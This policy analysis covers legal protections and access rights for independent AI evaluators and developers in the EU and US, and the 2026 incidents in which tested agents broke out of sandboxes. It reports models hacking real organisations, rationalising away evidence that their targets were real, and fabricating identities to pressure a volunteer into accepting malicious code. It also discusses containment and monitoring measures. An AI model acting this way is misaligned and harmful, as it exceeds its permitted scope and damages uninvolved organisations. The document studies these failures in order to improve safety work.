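| When the developer can skip it | If the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed, or no qualified evaluator can be found | If the model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed |

A new model counts as "similarly safe" only if it scores no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and no known change would make it materially more dangerous. The exception therefore suits minor updates, and a new flagship model will rarely qualify.

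The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator could matter more. The developer has to search early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 working days. If it finds nobody, it can proceed with the release, provided it accounts for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for risks from biological weapons or loss of control, and several of them already have long assignments at OpenAI or Anthropic. A shortage of evaluators could therefore weaken the rule even if everyone acts in good faith.

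Developers could also dispute what words such as "adequate" and "as appropriate" require. The period of 20 working days is clearer, and much longer than Apollo and AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the Code gives it as an example of a suitable period, so a developer could try to justify a shorter one.

The developer also has to tell the AI Office what access it gave the evaluators, and include any of their reports that confidentiality rules allow it to share. The Office can then notice if one developer gave its evaluators three days and another gave them a month.

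The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic's money, so it might still qualify as an independent evaluator of Anthropic. However, it would fail the stricter test in the evaluators' open letter.

### A promise not to retaliate

The Code also contains something close to a safe harbour. The developer promises not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators because of their tests or what they publish. This appears to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions, which HackerOne's safe harbour doesn't. The evaluators have to meet five conditions:

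- They don't deliberately disrupt the service without permission.
- They don't deliberately access or use sensitive user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They don't deliberately use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety and security.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone, though disclosure under an agreed policy doesn't count as a threat.
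- They follow the developer's published procedure for reporting flaws.

The procedure for reporting flaws can't let the developer delay or block publication for more than 30 working days (about six weeks) unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the finding would materially increase the risk. OpenAI's bug bounty only aims to authorise publication within 90 days. The Code also meets Longpre and colleagues' main demand, that developers not have sole discretion over who has met the conditions.

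The promise appears in the part of the Code about access after release, and it most naturally reads as protecting the evaluators to whom the developer gives that access. A student who buys an ordinary subscription and starts testing probably isn't covered. The pharmacist who tests a chatbot's medical advice would also struggle to get that access. The Code lists four systemic risks that developers must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but it would be hard to argue that a wrong dose of a common medicine is one.

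### What signing the Code means

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that matters to evaluators. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025).

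Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which the Commission says will reduce paperwork and increase legal certainty. However, the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove in another way that they do.

Meta could therefore argue that thorough internal testing satisfies the Act. The Commission could reply that internal tests alone aren't enough for a very capable model, and Virkkunen's remarks suggest it would. A court may eventually have to decide, but until then the duty to admit outside evaluators is firmest for companies that chose to accept it.

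An evaluator may also be unable to enforce a developer's promises under the Code herself, because the developer makes them to the Commission. If the developer closed her account over a critical article, she could complain to the AI Office. If it sued her in California, she could show the judge the promise, but the judge might not treat a voluntary European code as binding.

### The right to study social media platforms

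Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a legal right to data. It applies to platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The procedure for accessing non-public data took effect in October 2025.

A researcher who wants such data must first become a "vetted researcher". She applies to the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, in the country where the platform has its European base, often Ireland. She can also apply through the coordinator in her own country, which makes an initial assessment. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, show that she can keep the data secure, and ask for no more data than she needs. She must also publish her results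 free of charge.

The research must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children's health, or assess what the platform is doing about them. If the coordinator approves the project, it sends the request to the platform.

The platform then has 15 days to object, and can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It also has to propose another way to meet the researcher's needs. The coordinator decides whether to change the request. If AI evaluators had a similar procedure, Anthropic would have had to persuade a regulator before withholding evidence from them on grounds of commercial secrecy.

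Article 40 also gives researchers a simpler right to a platform's public data, and the main enforcement so far has concerned this right. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act. One was obstructing researchers, for instance through terms that banned them from collecting its public data automatically. The others concerned its paid blue checkmarks and its advertising database. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

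The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and took almost two years to reach its decision against the company. Social media researchers can often still study old posts after such a delay, but an AI developer may have replaced a model several times by then. AI evaluators would therefore need much faster decisions.

The Digital Services Act covers AI only where it forms part of a designated service, as Grok does on X. A chatbot on its own website is covered only if the Commission designates it. The Commission opened an investigation into X in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation concerns X's handling of the risks, not researchers' access, but a vetted researcher might ask X for records of how often Grok produced such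 images. The researcher would find it much harder to use a right to platform data to obtain Grok's weights or test an unreleased version.

### American audits and incident reports

California, New York and Illinois require developers of frontier models to report certain safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their safety frameworks (LaRoche, 2026, *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*).

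California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. It does not require them to admit any evaluators, and a developer could apparently comply by reporting that it had used none. Developers may still invite evaluators to avoid embarrassment, since journalists and customers can compare their disclosures with those of competitors.

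Illinois goes further and will require developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, but no particular evaluator can insist on doing it. An auditor who checks whether a developer followed its own framework mainly needs its policies, test records and staff, and a developer with a weak framework could pass that audit every year. To find out whether the framework is any good, the auditor would also need to test the model.

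California's legislature passed AB 1405 in August 2026 to set up a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a developer or regulator find a suitable auditor and can make misconduct easier to report, but it doesn't give registered auditors the right to see anything. The FRONTIER Act doesn't give evaluators any rights either, because it is still a bill in Congress.

### Evidence that may disappear

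LaRoche criticises the state laws because they require developers to report incidents without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a supplier's computers and the developer reports it on time. Three months later, an investigator wants to know whether the agent had tried the same thing before. If the developer routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, she can't find out, even if it gives her all the access she asks for.

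The Hugging Face inquiry's findings about the agents' message board and apparent motives depended on records that OpenAI had kept.

The European Code deals with this problem more directly. Its preamble warns that information about an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer notices, so the developer needs a system for recording it beforehand. Developers that sign also agree to keep the relevant documentation for at least five years, but they decide which information is relevant. A fixed list, including agents' transcripts and the settings of each test, would be easier to enforce.

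### Government institutes that rely on agreements

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have some of the best access of any evaluators, but no law obliges developers to provide it. CAISI works through "voluntary agreements" (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

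Hatheway argues that CAISI isn't independent enough of the industry. CAISI calls itself the industry's main point of contact in government and concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. She would prefer a network of institutes at universities and non-profits, with their own computers and stable funding, that could also test for problems such as breaches of privacy. The network would produce more varied research, though the institutes would still need the developers' permission to see more than customers do.

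Agreements do have advantages. A developer may show a friendly institute information that it would resist disclosing in a formal investigation, such as known weaknesses in its safeguards. An institute can also start work before a model reaches the market, when the AI Office's powers are in dispute.

But an agreement can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with safety. The Trump administration reportedly asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to share new models with the British institute before release. In October 2026 it was said to have dropped the request. American developers can now apparently give the institute early access without defying their government, but a future administration could make the same request. Britain could not have compelled them to share the models, because AISI has no legal right to see them. A developer that turned away the AI Office's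 experts at its government's request would risk a fine and, in a serious case, exclusion from the European market.

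## Should developers gain legal protection for submitting to evaluation?

The EU can fine developers that refuse to give evaluators access. Lawmakers can also reward developers that submit to evaluation by giving them a better position in court if something later goes wrong. Like the legal protection for researchers who test AI systems, this is called a safe harbour, but it protects the company being evaluated.

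Legal protection for testers and legal protection for developers can work against each other. Suppose a pharmacist, protected by a safe harbour for testers, finds that a chatbot recommends dangerous doses and reports this to the developer, which ignores her. A patient then follows the chatbot's advice and falls ill. The patient's lawyer could use the pharmacist's report to show that the developer was careless. But if the law also shields any developer whose chatbot an auditor has certified, the patient may still lose the case.

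### Why a developer might prefer not to look

To win a negligence case, a victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Test results can help the victim, because a company that knew about a danger and released the product anyway looks worse than one that didn't know. A court may also award punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's loss to punish the company. A developer therefore has a reason not to look for flaws that it may be unable to fix completely.

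For example, suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw, and a flawed model has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident. The developer would owe $50 million for an accident if it hadn't known about the flaw and $200 million if it had. A test costs $0.3 million and would let the developer halve the risk of an accident at no further cost.

| What the developer does | Expected cost |
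|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 10% × 20% × $50m = $1m |
| Tests, without legal protection | $0.3m + 10% × 10% × $200m = $2.3m |
| Tests, and its knowledge can't increase the damages | $0.3m + 10% × 10% × $50m = $0.8m |
| Tests, and gets complete immunity | $0.3m |

Without protection, the developer saves $1.3 million by not testing, although the test would halve the chance of an accident. Limited protection is enough to make the test worthwhile. Complete immunity makes testing cheaper still, but it removes the financial reason to repair the flaw, because the developer pays $0.3 million whether or not it acts on the results.

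The calculation depends on courts being lenient towards developers that didn't test. If a court treated the failure to test as recklessness and awarded $200 million, skipping the test would cost an expected $4 million, and the developer would test even without a safe harbour. The case for protection is weaker where courts already expect careful companies to test.

### The Texas defence

The Texas AI act, in force since January 2026, links a defence directly to testing. It bans a few uses of AI, such as systems intended to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. The state's attorney general enforces it and can seek fines of up to $200,000 for a violation that can't be cured, or up to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

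Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a court can't find a company liable if the company discovers a violation through feedback from another person or through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". An outside researcher's report could therefore protect the developer, although the same chapter doesn't protect the researcher.

The defence addresses a deterrent to testing. After a consumer complains, the attorney general can demand a developer's performance measures and a list of its system's known limitations, so a developer that tests thoroughly has more to hand over. But the defence doesn't require the developer to report or repair what it finds. Read literally, it would let a developer discover a violation, continue it and still avoid a fine. A court might resist that reading. Another section gives companies 60 days to cure a violation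 after the attorney general notifies them, which suggests legislators expected violations to stop.

The defence may add little in practice. Most of the bans apply only if the company intended the harm, while red-teamers mostly find behaviour that nobody intended. The attorney general can't seek fines over a system that nobody has deployed, so testing before release would carry little risk under the act even without the defence. Every defendant also starts with a presumption that it used reasonable care, even if it has tested nothing. The defence covers only the state's own cases under the act, so an injured person could apparently still sue for negligence.

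### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI systems. The company agrees a plan with a national authority, which then advises it on how to comply. If the company keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, authorities can't fine it for breaking the Act.

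Participants in the European sandbox still have to compensate anyone their experiments injure. A company isn't fined for an honest mistake, but it still has a financial reason to prevent accidents, which makes the sandbox safer for the public than a general immunity. The authority also sees the tests as they happen and can stop them if it finds a serious risk that the company can't reduce.

The sandbox arrangement suits a hospital's diagnostic tool better than a new flagship model, because national authorities usually run the sandboxes, while the European Commission supervises the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. An authority that has advised a company for months may also be reluctant to admit that its advice was wrong.

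Texas has a sandbox too, with what Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls "limited safe harbors for testing AI".

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

California's SB 813 originally offered developers much more. Private bodies designated by the state's attorney general would certify AI models and applications, and certification would protect developers from lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this approach, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifiers. Its co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios, in *Bill spotlight* (2025), that the scheme would not remove all risk but would create "a system of less risk than the industry standard".

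Legislators weakened the protection in stages, as the table shows.

| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in court | What an injured person could do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A defence to claims for injury or property damage | Sue only over intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care | Sue, but produce evidence against the presumption |
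| Signed in September 2026 | The audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Sue as before |

The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected other companies as well as the developer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a firm that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The firm notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and a car kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held the firm or the software's developer liable.

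The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that covered only developers. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a victim could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. By January 2026, the summary of the bill in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) included no protection from lawsuits. TechNet, an industry group, now complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives".

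The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit. A state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The clause about lawsuits probably changes little. The Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the original bill, arguing that courts could already consider whether a company met good safety standards. The clause does, though, make it harder for a victim's lawyer to dismiss an audit as irrelevant.

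SB 813 therefore leaves the original problem largely unsolved. An audit may help a developer's defence if it finds that the developer took good precautions, but it may help the victim if it records a warning the developer ignored. Developers still have other reasons to take part. The Judiciary Committee suggested that certification might be worth having simply because customers and government buyers would trust it.

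Other states have been cautious too. Fathom says Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) ordered only a study of whether such a scheme is feasible.

### Which safeguards answer which objection

A complete defence leaves injured people to bear the cost of accidents the developer could have prevented. A rebuttable presumption is fairer, because a victim who can show carelessness still wins. But the evidence is usually in the developer's files, and finding it takes time and expert witnesses, so a victim with a modest claim might give up. Lawmakers could avoid this by waiving only fines or punitive damages and keeping victims' right to compensation, much as the European sandbox does.

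Certifiers compete for clients, and the Judiciary Committee feared that this would tempt them to lower their standards. Clients would have even more reason to look for an easy audit if it protected them from lawsuits. The signed version of SB 813 lets a developer pay its auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. An Ohio Legislature bill would make certifiers specify measurable targets for reducing each risk, which would make a lenient standard easier to spot.

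A stronger safeguard is to make certifiers liable for careless work. Under the first version of SB 813, the worst penalty a certifier faced was losing its designation. Even industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, asked for auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence, in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). If victims could sue a negligent certifier, it would have a reason to refuse to certify a model it hadn't examined properly. But a small non-profit could not afford to insure itself against a catastrophe, so unlimited liability might leave only the largest consultancies in business. A cap on damages would reduce this risk.

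If certification brings complete immunity, nobody has a financial reason to keep testing a model once it is certified. The Judiciary Committee thought the March 2025 version of SB 813 would even discourage companies from examining the certified models they used, because intentional misconduct would be harder to prove against a company that didn't know about a flaw. The best answer is to withdraw protection from any company that conceals a flaw or fails to act on it. To stay protected, developers would have to tell the certifier about new incidents and repair flaws by a deadline. The Texas defence has no such condition.

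With all three safeguards, a developer would still get a valuable assurance that courts and regulators wouldn't punish it for finding a flaw that it reported and tried to fix. It wouldn't get what Fathom first proposed, and some developers might decide that the remaining benefit wasn't worth an audit.

### Evidence from data breaches and pollution

American states have tried similar bargains in cybersecurity. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to certain lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard. The business has to prove this in court rather than get certified by an auditor, so it has no incentive to find a lenient one. Utah passed a similar law in 2021, but withholds the defence from a company that knew of the threat behind the breach and didn't act in reasonable time. It is hard to tell whether these laws prevent breaches,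 because insurers and customers also push businesses to adopt these standards.

Environmental law offers better evidence. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. Under the current version of this Audit Policy, a company generally has 21 days to report a violation and 60 to correct it. The agency can waive the punitive part of the fine, but it can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules. Violations that cause serious harm don't qualify.

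*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the EPA's self-audit policy with those the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically minor and often concerned missing paperwork. Companies may have fixed their serious problems quietly, or never looked for them. An AI developer might similarly report jailbreaks that make its chatbot swear but keep quiet about evidence that the model deceives its supervisors.

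*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) reports a more favourable result. It compared facilities that had disclosed violations with similar ones that hadn't, and found that the disclosers later had better compliance and environmental performance. The EPA also inspected them less, which their later record appears to justify. But the facilities chose whether to disclose, so the managers who did may have been planning to improve anyway.

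An earlier study, *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008), found that companies' facilities were more likely to disclose their own violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, and if the law gave them immunity for what they disclosed. This suggests that both legal protection and the threat of being caught encourage disclosure.

A promise to reduce fines works best when everyone knows what counts as a violation. A factory can usually tell whether it has exceeded a legal limit on emissions, but experts still disagree about how to test an AI model for deception.

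### Protection for developers that work together

Developers also want legal protection for cooperating with one another. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. If two developers agreed to delay their next models until evaluators had finished testing them, a court might rule the agreement illegal, even if safety was the only motive.

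In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would protect companies that share information about serious security risks or help one another address them. These risks include weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI. The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of a model. A jailbreak that extracts instructions for making a nerve agent from five companies' models would qualify as a serious security risk, but dangerous medical advice probably wouldn't.

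The bill includes several of the safeguards that the early versions of SB 813 lacked:

- The companies have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was essentially their only purpose.
- They must notify the Justice Department in writing before a joint delay or restriction begins, though they don't need its approval.
- A company that receives information must have controls to limit its use for other purposes.
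- The government can ask a court to stop the cooperation if it is likely to increase security risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

However, the bill exempts the notices from freedom-of-information requests, so journalists and evaluators couldn't check whether an agreed delay matched the stated danger.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers helped develop the proposal, gives some evidence that the problem is real. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law". They had discussed how to identify distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, but not how to counter it. The article acknowledges that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage cooperation. A company that does not want to cooperate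 for such reasons could still cite legal risk.

They point to cybersecurity as a precedent. In 2014 the federal competition authorities said that antitrust law shouldn't stop companies from sharing information about threats, and the following year Congress passed a law protecting such sharing. They say this made the law much clearer, but don't report whether companies shared more as a result.

The bill could also hinder independent testers. To stop distillation, developers might share details of suspicious accounts and patterns of use. A researcher who sends a model thousands of systematic prompts can look much like someone trying to copy it, so if one developer wrongly suspects her, she could lose her accounts with several others. The bill's protection for sharing information doesn't cover boycotts, but each developer could still independently decide to ban her after reading the warning.

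## What harm can protected or privileged testing do?

Safe harbours and access agreements protect evaluators and developers, but some tests in 2026 harmed other organisations when the AI agents being tested broke into their computers. Evaluators can also fail to protect secrets that developers share with them, or publish a flaw that attackers then use.

### Break-ins during Irregular's tests

To measure how well a model can hack, evaluators usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using it for attacks. They then give the model an exercise in a simulated network, such as finding secret data on another machine. This is safe only if the model can't reach anything outside the simulation.

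Irregular, a security firm, runs cybersecurity tests of AI models for leading developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into three real organisations during Irregular's tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one incident, a model attacked a company whose name matched that of the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The first two organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the break-ins.

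Three other developers then disclosed similar cases.

| Developer | What its models reached | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations, and others in a fourth incident | 30 July and September |
| OpenAI | A real website | 4 August |
| Meta | An outside organisation, where the model changed a website's database | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies' systems | 18 September |

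Nobody outside these companies knows how many organisations their models broke into, and Irregular gave no total. Several models attacked the same website, so adding up the table would count some victims twice. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all its customers' disclosures to one problem in a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several break-ins a single incident.

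Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures, six runs out of 141,006, come to about 1 in 23,500. Even at that rate, an evaluator who made 10,000 runs would have a substantial chance of at least one accident:

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 ≈ 35%

This is only a rough guide, because it treats every run as equally risky. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same exercise.

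### Who was responsible

Anthropic and Irregular both failed to check that the test environment was sealed, and neither watched the runs closely enough to stop them. Irregular had also given its fictional company a name that belonged to a real website. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, cited time pressure, and the company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. Meta blamed Irregular's configuration, but a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment and monitoring, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

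Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, treats the break-ins mainly as a failure to manage a supplier, since the models were doing what the exercise asked. Anthropic took a similar view in July, but in September it reported that the models' own behaviour was also at fault. They had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the software-package incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So evaluators need containment that works even if the model doesn't stop itself.

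Anthropic's first search had also missed some transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident, which dated from January, while gathering records for METR to investigate. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

### The UK institute's open internet connection

The accident at AISI had a different cause. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under realistic conditions. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, as its agreements allowed.

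AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI investigated and found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

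AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. It stopped every run within an hour. It had no monitoring specific to the exercise, and it admits that it didn't reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved. Some prompts also contained errors that led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within the rules.

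About 8 per cent of AISI's runs went wrong, more than 800 times the rate that Irregular reports. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI counted failed break-in attempts as well as successful ones, and ran one unusually difficult exercise. But they suggest that accident rates depend heavily on how evaluators set up a test.

### Pauses and stricter conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and later restarted them under new rules. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to a person quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). AISI now requires a specific justification for allowing internet access.

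Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

- They run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
- They first have the model try to escape, under close human supervision, to find weaknesses in the environment.
- They check that the model can solve the exercise without breaking the rules.
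- They tell the model what it may and may not do, instead of merely telling it that it has no internet access.
- They monitor each run as it happens and end it if the model goes beyond the agreed scope.

These conditions address most of what went wrong at Irregular and AISI, but they also make tests slower and less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without internet access may underestimate what a model could do for them. Anthropic therefore still allows internet access for some tests, if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its scope.

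The conditions don't apply to people who test Anthropic's ordinary products, and there is little reason they should. A pharmacist who asks a chatbot about medicines can't accidentally break into a company, because the chatbot only answers her questions. The accidents are evidence about the risks of agents with hacking tools and few safeguards. Outsiders get to use such agents through privileged access rather than a safe harbour.

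### What evaluators can leak

An evaluator that works with several developers holds secrets from all of them. METR's most sensitive information includes model designs, training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR also holds access keys for unreleased models and for models without their usual safeguards, and a thief could use these keys to carry out attacks.

METR (2026) explained in February that it divides its information into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers testing it can see its answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions and learn, for example, that denying they have access to one model can reveal something about another, and that a bet on a public forecasting site can give away inside knowledge. METR also tells staff not to use non-public information when they comment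 on developers, which protects secrets but limits what staff can say about risks.

These precautions didn't prevent two security incidents that METR (2026) disclosed in August. In March, attackers stole a key from a researcher's personal server, which a software fault had left open to the public. Over three weeks, they used it to spend about $600,000 in credits running models. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing and the developer had provided the credits free, with no spending limit. The key gave access only to models that the public could already use.

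In the second incident, in May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff. At the time, a flaw in one of METR's public websites could have exposed unpublished test data, including some sensitive material that METR had put in the wrong database. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the flaw. An independent security researcher found it and reported it privately. METR fixed it and paid the researcher a reward, so good-faith testing made an evaluator safer too.

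METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. Developers could help by putting a spending limit on every key. METR's account is unusually frank, although METR showed a draft to several AI companies and made minor wording changes. Other evaluators publish much less about their security, so readers can't tell whether METR's record is better or worse than average.

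### When publishing a flaw makes it more dangerous

Evaluators can also cause harm by publishing the flaws they find. Publishing a flaw lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on the developer to fix it, but it also informs attackers. Delaying publication until a set deadline can reduce the total harm.

Suppose a few attackers already know about a flaw and cause $10,000 of harm a day. Full publication would raise this to $50,000 a day until the developer repairs the flaw. The repair takes 40 days, but without a deadline the developer would take a year to get round to it.

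| When the tester publishes | Harm before the repair |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 40 × $50,000 = $2m |
| After 90 days, just as the developer finishes the repair | 90 × $10,000 = $0.9m |
| Never | 365 × $10,000 = $3.65m |

The delay reduces total harm, but for 90 days users face a risk nobody has told them about. If attackers were already causing $50,000 of harm a day, publishing immediately would be better, because it would end the harm after 40 days instead of 90.

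If the developer can't fix a flaw, as often happens with jailbreaks, publishing the method would help attackers for as long as people used the model, and a developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The tester might instead publish which models are affected and how often they fail, and give the method only to the developers and a few other evaluators. A hospital could then stop using an affected chatbot without attackers being told how to exploit it. Some attackers might still work out the method from her description, and most readers couldn't check the result themselves.

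After the break-ins, Anthropic released a transcript of the software-package incident, but said in July that it couldn't yet release others because it had to protect the organisations affected. This partial disclosure was reasonable, but outsiders had little evidence to challenge Anthropic's first explanation, which it revised in September.

Delays can also protect companies from embarrassment. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, about seven weeks before Google publicly confirmed its case. Some of the companies that Gemini had broken into may have needed that time to secure their systems. But Irregular said in its August account that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, even though Google hadn't yet done so. A safe harbour could allow a delay to protect victims and still require the evaluator to publish the number of incidents promptly.

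### Should a safe harbour cover harm to outsiders?

Suppose an evaluator takes every recommended precaution, but her agent finds an unknown way out of the test environment and damages a small company's database. The developer's safe harbour doesn't bind the company, which never agreed to take part.

It is still unsettled who pays for the harm from the 2026 accidents. In August, none of the companies involved (Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) would tell reporters whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Lawmakers could choose among three approaches to deciding who pays.

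| Approach | What happens to the victim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No protection for the tester | Can sue, but may lose if the tester was careful | Legal costs may drive out small evaluators even if they would win |
| Protection if the tester met containment standards | Bears the loss if the tester met them | Standards may be out of date |
| Compulsory insurance, with compensation owed even if nobody was careless | Gets paid by the insurer | Insurers have little data with which to set a price |

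Evaluators with no protection have a strong reason to be careful. But they may avoid the tests most likely to reveal a dangerous ability, since those are also the most likely to go wrong.

Conditional protection rewards precautions, and Anthropic's list could serve as a first draft of the standards. But AISI says open internet access and disabled filters were common practice in such evaluations. A standard based on common practice in early July would have protected the set-up that failed later that month. Standards would therefore need frequent updates. Someone other than the developers would also need to write them, because developers might use them to shift blame onto evaluators. Evaluators would have to keep records of each test's configuration, as SC Media recommends, or nobody could tell afterwards whether they had met the standards.

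Compulsory insurance helps victims the most, but it could be expensive. For example, if one evaluation in 50 caused an accident and the average accident cost $5 million, an insurer would have to charge at least $100,000 per evaluation. METR could probably afford that from its donations, but a university laboratory probably couldn't.

It seems fairest to protect evaluators who meet the containment standards from prosecution and punitive damages, while preserving victims' right to compensation. For tests that need privileged access, the developer should buy the insurance, because it decides to switch off the safeguards and also benefits from the results. People who only send prompts to an ordinary chatbot needn't be insured.

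### Comparing the harm with undiscovered flaws

The tests that went wrong also revealed how seriously Anthropic's models could misbehave, which the company says its checks before release had not shown. It has since added tests for this behaviour. Without the accidents, people might have discovered the problem only after giving an agent real responsibilities.

Evaluators could have learned much of what the accidents revealed without putting anyone at risk. Anthropic later rebuilt the software-package exercise as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 per cent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. A model may behave differently, however, if it recognises the simulation. It is therefore better to compare careful tests with no tests, and the accidents of 2026 mostly show what happened when evaluators left out precautions they could have taken.

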